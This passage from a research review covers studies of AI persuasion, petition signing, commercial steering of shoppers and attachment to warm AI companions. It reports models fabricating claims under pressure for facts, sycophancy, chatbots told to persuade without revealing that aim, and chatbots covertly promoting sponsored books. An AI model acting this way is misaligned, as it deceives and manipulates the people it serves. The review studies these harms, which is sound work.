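| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Claims rated inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

A person who talked with the most persuasive combination would therefore hear roughly six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

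"It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. He suspects that a model pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts making them up. To test whether falsehoods themselves persuade, the researchers told one model to fabricate information. The model did not become significantly more persuasive, but the test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive, which is better evidence.

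That finding also suggests that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants had little chance to check what they read, so they may have responded less to the evidence than to how well informed the chatbot seemed. If so, a long list of statistics can persuade people partly by making the chatbot seem competent, and it is misleading to treat information and trust as rival explanations.

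Companies can also change a model's persuasiveness without announcing it, and perhaps without intending to. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which they believed to be the same size. The later version was 3.5 points more persuasive. They estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points. The later version's share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trained the two versions, so the researchers could not identify the cause.

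Small models can also be made about as persuasive as some larger ones. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most, then had it choose among at least 12 drafts at every turn. This raised the effect of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o.

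### Dialogue and tailoring

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether conversation persuades people more than text by having some participants read a 200-word argument written by the same model instead of talking with it. Conversation was more persuasive by 2.9 points with GPT-4o (41% more than the text) and by 3.6 points with GPT-4.5 (52% more). These figures imply that the text alone moved people by about 7 points, roughly two-thirds of the effect of conversation.

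The remaining third combines the effects of everything a conversation has and a short text lacks: longer exposure, more facts, answers to the reader's own objections and the sense of talking with someone. The experiment can't separate these effects, but the sense of a human-like partner can have added at most about 3 or 4 points if the other differences helped at all. Smaller studies had found no advantage for conversation, possibly because an effect of this size is hard to detect with a few hundred people per group.

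Tailoring arguments to the individual added little to AI's persuasiveness in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. They tried giving the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons, training models on personal data such as age and party, and using such data to choose the most persuasive reply. On average, personalisation added 0.4 points, and no method added more than 1. Salvi's results seem to contradict this, since GPT-4 clearly outperformed people only when it had personal details. But Hackenburg compared a personalised model with an unpersonalised one, whereas Salvi's 81% figure compares personalised GPT-4 with a human. GPT-4's advantage over humans was statistically significant only with personalisation, but that doesn't establish that personalisation made the difference.

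*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes a similar problem in the other early studies. Every persuasive conversation in Costello's experiment was tailored to the participant, so nobody could tell how well an untailored one would have worked. Lin and colleagues analysed their conversations afterwards and initially identified personalisation as the most effective strategy, but they found no significant difference when they added a group that received untailored replies. Any chatbot adapts to some extent by answering what the user has just written, and knowing the user's age and party as well appears to add little.

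### Warmth and voice

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan and colleagues, who also ran the quiz in which people agreed more with a warm chatbot's wrong answers, tested whether warmth and tailoring make a chatbot's argument more persuasive. They invented a city with worsening floods and a system of automatic flood barriers. The 407 participants read that experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. An assistant built on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, drawing on the same prewritten arguments for everyone. The warm versions also praised the participant's questions and added emojis. The tailored versions explained the arguments through the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

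The neutral, untailored assistant persuaded best. With warmth alone or tailoring alone, people's confidence in the experts fell about 7 points less on a 100-point scale. With both cues, the assistant did about as well as with neither. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references may have revealed an intent to persuade, and that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent. Tailored answers were also about 21 words longer, with analogies that added no information about the budget. The differences between the versions were only just statistically significant, and the effects of warmth alone and tailoring alone were no longer significant when the researchers controlled for the length and readability of the answers. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the cues did not help than that they made the assistant less persuasive.

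Many participants changed their minds even when the chatbot had a plain manner. In each of the four groups, between 54% and 60% of those who had approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation, and neither cue detectably changed this. The arguments contained only opinions and no factual claims, so an AI doesn't need statistics to persuade people who know nothing about a subject. But no group read the same arguments without a chatbot, and some participants may have switched simply because the case against the budget came last.

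In the same experiment, people who trusted the assistant's competence more lost more confidence in the experts, while those who felt more emotionally secure with it lost less, after the researchers controlled for the other kind of trust. People may therefore find a chatbot comforting without accepting its arguments. However, the researchers asked about trust after the decision, so people may have adjusted their opinion of the assistant to fit what they had just done.

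Earlier tests suggest that speech makes an AI seem more human than emojis do. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied persuasion in spoken conversation. Their 616 British participants rated, from 0 to 10, whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes and could interrupt it as they would a person. The researchers told the model to maintain either that feminism had gone too far or that it had not gone far enough, or they gave it no position. They never told it to persuade anyone. A control group instead recorded a short statement of their own views.

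The "not far enough" model moved opinions by 0.96 points in its direction, nearly a tenth of the scale, and the "too far" model moved them by 0.38 in the opposite direction. The model with no assigned position also moved opinions, by 0.37 points toward "not far enough". Frantzi and colleagues attribute this shift to a leaning the model acquired in training, though better arguments on one side, or reluctance to sound anti-feminist, could also have contributed. The experiment had no group that typed, so it shows that persuasion works by voice but not whether voice makes it stronger than text does.

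Content mattered more than pleasantness here as well. The model brought in outside evidence in 98% of the conversations where it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, and in 88% of those where it argued that feminism had gone too far. In the "too far" conversations, it also hedged or changed the subject more often, and it engaged with the reasons of only about a quarter of the people who disagreed. These patterns are consistent with the difference in persuasion but don't prove what caused it.

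Frantzi and colleagues also looked for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user beyond what the facts support. They found it in 87% to 98% of conversations, depending on the version, but it did not predict how far opinions moved. People in the sycophantic conversations felt better, thought the AI agreed with them more and found it more persuasive. Because so few conversations were free of sycophancy, the estimate is imprecise. It is compatible with an effect of about half a point in either direction, which is larger than the entire shift from the model without a position. There is better evidence that people judge their own persuasion poorly, since they rated the three versions as about equally persuasive although one had moved opinions much further than the others.

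### Believing that the partner is human

None of these experiments varied whether people thought they were talking to a human. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) did so in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, with 955 people who held either a conspiracy belief or another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific one. GPT-4o argued against each person's belief over two rounds of conversation. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was an "expert". Separately, they had the model write either neutrally or in a human conversational style. The factual case against the belief stayed much the same across conditions, so this is one of the few clean tests of what human-likeness adds.

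Seeming human had no detectable effect on persuasion. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs, and neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. A Bayesian analysis strongly favoured a model that left both out. Peter, West and Riemer, among others, have suggested that human-like cues make AI more persuasive. But Boissin and colleagues conclude that, at least in correcting false beliefs, it is the facts that persuade people, and that a human expert who could assemble them as quickly would do equally well.

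The main weakness is that the word "expert" only implied that the partner was human. In their comments afterwards, 45% of people in the expert group clearly described their partner as human and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. More people dropped out of the expert group than the AI group, but the result held when the researchers counted dropouts as unpersuaded.

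Ballot and colleagues got a different result with conspiracy theories about COVID-19. They expected people to resist an AI less than a person, because people don't need to save face in front of a machine. Participants talked with a chatbot labelled either as an AI or as a human, such as a journalist or a communication student, but the model's instructions were the same under both labels. Compared with a control group, confidence in the theory fell by 7.9 points under the AI label and by 13.8 under the human label. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, participants also considered the supposed human more neutral and less of a threat to their freedom to decide for themselves.

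This is the best evidence that seeming human adds to persuasion, but the researchers weakened it by excluding 87 people from the human-label group who suspected that their partner wasn't human. Judging from the sample sizes, that was about a third of the group, and the AI-label group had no equivalent exclusion. The people who remained may have been more trusting. They started with about the same confidence in the theories as the people who were excluded, but that doesn't measure how readily they believed what they were told. If the excluded people had not changed their minds at all, the average drop in the human-label group would have been about 9 points, close to the 7 points in the AI-label group. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much of the difference between the groups could depend on the exclusions.

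Both results may still be right. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to who is speaking when the subject affects them personally, as health does, and that the public had become warier of chatbots by the time they ran their study. Because the human label concerns mistaken identity, it doesn't show whether a chatbot that everyone knows to be an AI gains anything from a human manner. Boissin tested this with conversational style and Yazan with warmth, and neither found a benefit.

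### What short experiments leave out

Of all the ingredients tested, factual content has the strongest support. That support comes largely from one circle of researchers, since Rand co-wrote the studies led by Costello, Lin, Hackenburg and Boissin. Their methods are public and Hackenburg's samples are very large, so this is no reason to dismiss the findings, but the field needs more replications by outsiders. Frantzi's results also fit the factual-content explanation. The flood experiment fits it less well, because opinions without any facts turned most of the budget's initial supporters against it.

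A more serious objection is that people come to a study with ideas about what AI knows and whose side it is on. In a randomised experiment, these ideas can't explain the differences between groups, but the facts may not persuade without them. Someone who thinks of ChatGPT as a neutral encyclopedia will accept statistics they would question from a party activist. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* supports this. In its experiment, ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of misconceptions about economics when they had been led to see it as politically biased. Ballot's participants likewise changed their minds more when they thought their partner was neutral.

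Human-likeness could affect this mental model slowly. A person who has talked with the same companion every evening for six months may regard it as a friend who has been right before and wants the best for them. A nine-minute conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot can't reproduce that, whatever the chatbot's tone. But the effect may not be larger in a long relationship, because familiarity also gives people time to notice errors, and the flood experiment found that emotional trust was associated with less persuasion. To settle the question, researchers would need to assign people to warm or neutral assistants for months and then have both versions make the same argument.

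Even if seeming human makes no single argument more persuasive, it could make people enjoy talking with a chatbot more, which would give the chatbot more opportunities to change their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues say the difficulty of keeping people in long political conversations is perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion outside the laboratory. In the six-country experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, people wrote more to the more human-like chatbot, although they didn't trust it more. Persuasion experiments don't capture this effect because they recruit and pay everyone to have roughly the same conversation.

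The effects of repeated conversations might then add up, but nobody can calculate the total from the existing results. If a third of each shift lasts a month, weekly conversations on the same issue could change someone's view much more than a single one. But people may reach a point where their views can't shift much further, or they may stop responding to facts they have already heard. Frantzi and colleagues think a substantial cumulative effect is conceivable, though they measured opinions only once, immediately after the conversation.

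### When persuasion helps

Much of this research began as an attempt to do good. People who believe conspiracy theories about health are more likely to refuse vaccines, and corrections usually have modest effects. Ballot and colleagues put the typical effect of debunking in health communication at d = 0.40, compared with 0.63 for their chatbot when it was correctly labelled as an AI. After talking with it, 12% of believers had moved past the midpoint of the belief scale into scepticism, against fewer than 1% of the control group, or about one additional sceptic for every nine believers who talked with it. Few human experts have the time or patience to answer each believer's reasons, and even fewer could recall the relevant evidence on demand.

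Models may also lose less accuracy when they argue for something true. In Costello's experiment, a professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. If Rand is right that models invent facts when they run out of real ones, a model arguing against a baseless theory should run out later than one defending an arbitrary political position. Models don't always have to trade accuracy for persuasiveness, either. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained open models on successful past conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points and persuasiveness stayed about the same.

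A health service could use such a chatbot without manipulating anyone, provided that it gave true reasons and did not hide that it was an AI. Disclosing this could make the chatbot much less effective, because in Ballot's figures the chatbot labelled as an AI had only a little over half the effect of the one that people believed was human.

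## From changed opinions to signatures, donations and purchases

Most of the persuasion experiments described so far ended with participants rating their agreement on a scale. Someone can move ten points toward a campaign's position without ever acting on it. One way to account for this is to assume that only some of the people persuaded will act. A calculation in *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* assumes that if ten people come round to COVID-19 vaccination in a survey, six will get vaccinated. Other studies it cites put the figure anywhere from about three to five or six.

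The message that most changes people's answers on a rating scale may not be the one that gets them to act, so effects on behaviour may not be a fixed fraction of effects on opinion. *Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations* describes online experiments in which 3,181 people read vaccination reminders. A video slightly increased their stated interest in the vaccine, while wording meant to make them feel the dose was already theirs did not. The same reminders produced a contrasting pattern when the researchers sent them to real patients. Findings about AI could mislead in the same way. Even if facts change opinions most and a warm manner adds nothing, these findings may not hold for behaviour.

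### Signing real petitions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured action directly in two preregistered studies with 14,779 British adults. In each study, they randomly assigned each participant to one of eight petitions that real organisations were running, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. Participants rated their support and then exchanged messages with a model such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6 for about seven minutes. The researchers instructed the model to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. A control group chatted with a model about something neutral, such as fluoride or recycling.

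Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they wanted to sign. Those who said yes could go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation and press a button to submit their signature to the real petition. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The studies used different models, instructions and petitions, so the larger figure doesn't show that AI had become more persuasive in between.

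The effects on money were smaller. In the first study, people could donate part of a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. Those who had talked with the persuasive model gave 8 pence more on average, or 4.9 pp more of the bonus. They were also 11.3 pp more likely to leave money they had raised with the petition's sponsor rather than redirect it to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. In the second study, the conversation shifted a similar choice about 25 pence by 6.1 pp. The researchers also offered the sponsor 3 pence for each click on the screen, up to 100 clicks. The conversation added only 2.3 clicks, and this effect was no longer significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

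All these figures compare a persuasive conversation with a chat about something else. No group read the same arguments in a leaflet or heard them from a person, so the rise in signatures can't be attributed to the conversational format, let alone to anything human-like about the conversation.

### Changing minds and mobilising supporters

The chatbot changed opinions much less than it increased signatures. In the second study, support for the petitions rose by 0.15 standard deviations, below the usual threshold for a small effect. Hackenburg and colleagues then checked whether the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most also gathered the most signatures. The correlation (r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no linear relationship) was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first study and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Neither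 differed significantly from zero.

Each of those data points is a version of the chatbot rather than a person, so the result doesn't mean that people sign petitions regardless of their opinions. The correlations are also very imprecise because they come from so few points. By a standard approximation, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.48 to 0.55 in the first study and from −0.60 to 0.79 in the second. Random error in each version's estimated effect also pulls the correlation toward zero, so the studies could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

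The results for factual information are more convincing. Telling the model to supply facts about the issue was again among the best ways to change opinions, but in the second study it raised signatures the least, by 16.2 pp compared with about 20 for the other strategies. The versions people said they learned more from also changed opinions more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two studies, but the correlations with signing were −0.15 and −0.16. Even these few data points were therefore enough to show a strong relationship with opinion change, and they showed no such relationship with signing.

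The other seven strategies covered emotion, identity, anticipated regret, planning, commitment, the impact of an individual's action, and a combination of all the strategies. The combination did best, at 23.7 percentage points, followed by planning at 21.2 and commitment at 20.6. Each strategy had only about 1,000 people, so gaps of two or three points could easily be due to chance. All eight strategies worked, and the choice of strategy affected signing less than it affected opinions.

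Hackenburg and colleagues explain the split with political scientists' distinction between persuasion and mobilisation. Information can persuade people who disagree, but those who already agree may need a push to act more than they need more information. In line with this, opinions changed mainly among people who had not initially supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who had. The researchers tested whether supporters' opinions had started too close to the top of the scale to rise, and found that this did not explain the pattern. The analysis was exploratory, so it needs a preregistered replication.

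If the explanation is right, many of the extra signatures came from people who already favoured what they signed. Persuading them to sign is a milder influence than changing their politics, although the models' aim was still hidden from them. It may also be more useful to a campaign, and a study that measured only opinions would largely miss it.

Whether changed beliefs lead to action also seems to depend on the subject. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India either talk with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read one-sided information cards. On public policy, the conversations changed more beliefs than the cards did and made more people willing to sign a petition, but they did not significantly increase donations. On investment, the conversations changed how people divided a hypothetical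 sum between two funds, and more people then staked a bonus on their choice. On health, a model instructed to use manipulative techniques changed more people's preference between two food supplements, but it did not make people significantly more willing to pay for a trial or consult an adviser. Because the comparison group also received one-sided information, this study comes closer than the petition study to showing what conversation adds.

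### AI against professional fundraisers

In one experiment using typed conversations, an AI increased charitable donations more than professional fundraisers did. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants typed with one or the other for about ten minutes, without being told which, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, so they had good reason to try. But they had to type, so participants could not see or hear them as they would in person.

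In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers made an AI reply about as slowly and briefly as expert human debaters, which cut its average message from 294 words to 55. People rated the slower AI 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale, but it changed their political opinions by 4.2 points less. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Any persuasiveness the AI gained by seeming more human was too small to make up for the lost information.

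About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations. Changes in political opinion lasted slightly better. Among people who returned five to ten months after talking with the AI, an initial shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9.

### Steering shoppers toward sponsored books

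Companies have an obvious use for AI that can influence what people choose. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). The paper also describes an earlier test in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price when their instructions gently favoured it.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how such instructions affect shoppers. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others asked a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The system randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time.

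The researchers also asked people whether they had noticed any promotion and, if so, which books were being promoted. The accuracy score below is the share of the books each person named that were sponsored, averaged across people. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
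| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no significant difference to shoppers' choices when the book descriptions were neutral. Telling the chatbot to promote the sponsored books raised the share of shoppers who chose one by 34 percentage points. Choices therefore depended far more on the seller's instructions than on the conversational format. The models described sponsored books at greater length and more enthusiastically, and they expressed reservations about the alternatives. Those reservations predicted people's choices better than any kind of praise did, although the researchers did not vary them experimentally.

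The "Sponsored" label, together with a warning at the start, lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 pp, which was not statistically significant. The researchers had chosen a sample size to detect differences of about 10 pp, so they may have missed a modest effect. They had also recruited the labelled group about two weeks after the unlabelled one, which slightly weakens the comparison. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed which books were sponsored but didn't realise that the chatbot's descriptions were slanted too.

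The researchers offered shoppers a choice between the book they had chosen and one dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuaded shoppers really wanted what they had chosen. But the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, and most people in every group preferred the dollar, so many of them probably had no strong preference for the chatbot to overcome. The chatbot steered people to the sponsored titles without making them more likely to keep a book, so a shop using it might sell different books rather than more of them.

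After people learned which books the system had promoted, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, but barely changed among those who had used the search page. Some people, including some who had seen the labels all along, evidently objected to the steering once they knew about it.

### Adding a face and a voice

A more human-like form did change choices in an experiment reported in *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups. Four groups each spoke aloud for at least five minutes with a different animated character: a beluga whale, a likeness of the activist Greta Thunberg, a likeness of the actor Emma Watson, or an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed with a text chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. All five agents had the same facts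 about packaging. Before and after, participants chose one product from each of four pairs. The two products in a pair cost the same, but one had less packaging.

People who talked with an animated character chose, on average, between 0.40 and 0.61 more low-packaging products out of four than people who had no conversation. The text chatbot had almost no effect. Its instructions closely matched those of the unnamed woman, but people who talked with her chose 0.40 more low-packaging products than people who used the chatbot. Participants might have guessed which choices the researchers hoped for, but those who used the text chatbot could have guessed too.

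This is some of the best evidence that a human-like form can affect what people choose, though it is unclear which part of the form mattered. Unlike the chatbot, the characters had a face and a voice, and people spoke to them instead of typing. Speech is also faster than typing, so the spoken conversations may have covered more in the same time. The whale did about as well as the human characters, so a human appearance wasn't necessary, but the whale still had human-like cues, such as talking about its home and family in the first person.

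The choices were simulated, so nobody bought anything. All four characters changed these choices, but only the whale significantly improved participants' general attitudes to the environment. None of the conversations significantly changed how much of a bonus participants pledged to a climate cause.

Two months later, 287 participants returned, and only the whale group still chose significantly more low-packaging products than the group without a conversation. This is weak evidence that one conversation has lasting effects, because the researchers had offered everyone another session in between. The whale group also did not differ significantly from the average of the other three character groups, so the whale may not have been especially memorable.

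### How many people would take part

The size of an effect in an experiment says little about its total impact until someone estimates how many people would have the conversation. For a petition, the calculation is:

extra signatures = people approached × share who take part × effect on those who take part

Suppose a campaign approaches a million people and the 19.7 percentage point effect holds for everyone who talks with its chatbot. The campaign gains 197,000 signatures if all million people talk with the chatbot, and 3,940 if 2% do.

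The lower figure is closer to what campaigns can expect. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a growing number of American campaigns used AI chatbots to text voters before the November 2026 elections. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) quotes a partner in a firm that runs such chatbots, who says that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. By these figures, between 0.5% and 2% of the people approached exchange that many texts, so even 2% is optimistic.

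Across the whole million, 3,940 signatures is a rise of about 0.4 percentage points. That is close to the effect of ordinary text messages on a different task, raising turnout in the 2018 American midterms, where they added 0.25 percentage points, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds*. Much of the apparent gap between AI and older campaign methods may come from comparing people who had a conversation with people who only received a message.

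Ben Tappin, who worked on both the petition and the fundraising studies, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that researchers focus too much on the effect per person. At 2% participation, raising a chatbot's effect from 12.8 to 19.7 pp would gain the campaign 1,380 signatures, while doubling participation would gain 3,940. Human-like cues could therefore matter simply by drawing more people into conversation.

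The 19.7 pp effect may not apply to the 2% who take part. Participants in the experiment had agreed to do a paid study and saw the petition at the end, whereas people who answer a campaign's text are self-selected. They may be mostly supporters, whom these conversations seem to mobilise best, or so committed that they would have signed anyway. An experiment that pays everyone to talk can't distinguish these possibilities. A campaign could do so by randomly choosing whom to text and counting signatures among everyone on its list, including those who never replied.

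Low participation is a much smaller obstacle for the companies that run popular assistants, because their users start the conversations. A shopper who asks a chatbot to recommend a book is already paying attention to the answer. Salvi and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly 23% of American consumers made a purchase with help from AI in December 2025.

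## Attachment and dependence over weeks of use

People tend to keep using popular assistants, and many do so for company. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults before running an experiment on this kind of use. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most of these users had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT rather than a companion app. Most of the experiments on trust and persuasion lasted one sitting, so they can't show how regularly using AI for company affects people.

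### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from wanting, the motivation to seek it out again. Normally the two rise and fall together, so someone who enjoys a café goes back to it and stops going if the food gets worse. In addiction, wanting can grow while liking falls, as when a gambler feels a stronger and stronger urge to play a machine that is less and less fun. This is a sign of dependence because falling pleasure should weaken the urge, so something other than enjoyment is sustaining it. How often the person comes back then no longer shows how much good the activity does them.

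A gap between liking and wanting doesn't prove that anything is wrong because, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge, excitement also fades in long human relationships while a healthy attachment deepens. But people in a good relationship come to understand each other better and benefit from the bond, so the researchers asked not only how much people liked and missed the AI, but also whether they felt increasingly understood by it and whether their mental health improved.

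### A dial for relationship-seeking

Relationship-seeking AI is a model that behaves as if it wanted a personal bond. It jokes, expresses emotion, claims to have had personal experiences, gradually discloses more about itself and shows interest in the user. A written instruction can produce this behaviour, but users can undo it by asking the model to act more like a tool. It is also hard to make an instruction exactly twice as strong.

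Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector instead. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers that turn them step by step into a prediction of the next word. Adding the right list of numbers partway through changes the style of what the model writes. To find that list, the researchers took about 16,000 examples in which the same message had two replies, one warm and personal and the other formal and detached. They adjusted the list until adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the detached ones more likely. They then applied it at the 31st layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta:

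new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The number λ controls how warm the model is. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at 1 it is very warm, and at −1 it is cold and formal. In a preliminary study with 297 people, the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with hardly any loss of coherence. The model also kept to its setting when simulated users asked it to change its manner halfway through a conversation. Models given only a written instruction shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25.

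Increasing λ also made the model more sycophantic. Its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, though the main experiment used a somewhat narrower range of λ. Participants may therefore have been responding partly to flattery, and the experiment can't separate the effects of flattery from those of warmth.

### Four weeks with a warm or a cold AI

In the main trial, the researchers randomly assigned each of the 2,028 adults to one of five settings of the dial (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1). Participants talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional and personal matters or British political issues, and whether the model could use summaries of earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session with the AI and answered more questions roughly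 a month later. Nearly nine in ten people completed each trial.

The main analysis compared the two warm settings with the two cold ones. An ordinary assistant falls between them, so the results probably overstate the effect of making a commercial assistant slightly less friendly. The table shows the average differences in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Warm AI compared with cold | Emotional topics compared with political |
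| --- | --- | --- |
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |

The researchers randomised manner and topic separately, so the results help to separate the effect of a human-like manner from the effect of confiding in an AI at all. Manner had more effect on how people saw the AI, while topic had more effect on how much they relied on it and told it. Users might therefore still depend on an assistant for emotional support even if the company removed every human-like cue. However, part of the difference in reliance may come from how it was measured. The researchers asked people whether they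 wished they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions and whether they had acted on its advice, and a debate about government policy gives little reason for either.

People clearly noticed when their model could draw on past conversations, but this memory barely affected how much they liked the AI. Warmth also created an impression of memory, since even among people whose model remembered nothing, the warm versions seemed 13 points more personalised than the cold ones.

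### Appeal fades while attachment grows

After the first conversation, people rated the warm AI 11 points more engaging than the cold one. By the twentieth, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Only about half of the change came from people tiring of the warm AI, and the rest came from people getting used to the cold one. Ratings of the warm AI fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold AI rose by 0.19 points per session, or nearly 4.

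Kirk and colleagues measured wanting by asking participants each week how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". This measure, which they call separation distress, was 6.04 points higher with the warm AI. It rose by about 1.9 points a week across all groups, and somewhat faster with the warm AI, while the sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, again faster with the warm AI. This fall is the main reason to doubt that the attachment resembled a deepening friendship.

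The growth in distress is less certain than the difference between the warm and cold AIs. Most of the growth came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the AI, so it may have been a reaction to the ending rather than to a bond that built up over the month. There was also no group that spent the month on something other than AI, and people might be a little sad at the end of any pleasant, paid routine. But everyone had the same routine, so it can't explain why people with the warm AI were sadder.

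Outside the laboratory, separation can hurt much more. In 2023, the company behind Replika, a popular companion chatbot, removed its erotic content after Italy imposed sanctions over children's access to it. *Chatbots as Social Companions* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2023) reports that users in romantic relationships with their chatbots were rebuffed, and that for some it felt like a real breakup.

Appeal, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at or near moderate warmth (λ = 0.5) and were lower at the warmest setting (λ = 1). People may find extreme warmth from a machine false or uncomfortable. A study that compared only the coldest and warmest settings would have missed the peak and underestimated the effect of moderate warmth.

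### Saying goodbye

People may say they are sad without caring much, so Kirk and colleagues also observed participants' behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants the servers would shut down and let them say goodbye to the AI or leave immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra pay, but 44% did so. Their separation distress averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who left immediately.

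Some of these goodbyes were presumably just politeness. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session, which implies a rate of roughly 28% after one session. This suggests that politeness alone does not explain the goodbyes after a month, although the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

The test gives weaker support to the idea that warmth causes attachment. People said goodbye most often to moderately warm models, but many also said goodbye to the coldest, and the overall difference between warm and cold was not significant. About 16% of people who said goodbye to the coldest model felt worse about the AI afterwards, perhaps because they had hoped for a friendlier last conversation. At the other settings, 2% to 3.5% felt worse.

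### One extra case in 23

Averages can hide people who move in opposite directions, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated how each participant's liking and wanting of the AI changed over time. Both rose for 45.2% of people and fell for 18.1%. For 13.8%, liking rose while wanting fell. For the remaining 23.0%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a signal of dependency.

This pattern was more common with the warm AI, with an odds ratio of 1.28. The reported figures imply that about 21% of people with the cold AI showed the pattern, so their odds (the share who showed it divided by the share who didn't) were 0.21 / 0.79, or about 0.266. Multiplying by 1.28 gives odds of 0.340 for the warm AI, which is a rate of 0.340 / 1.340, or 25.4%. The warm AI raised the rate by about 4.4 percentage points.

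Epidemiologists often express such a difference as the number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed to a risk for one additional person to be affected:

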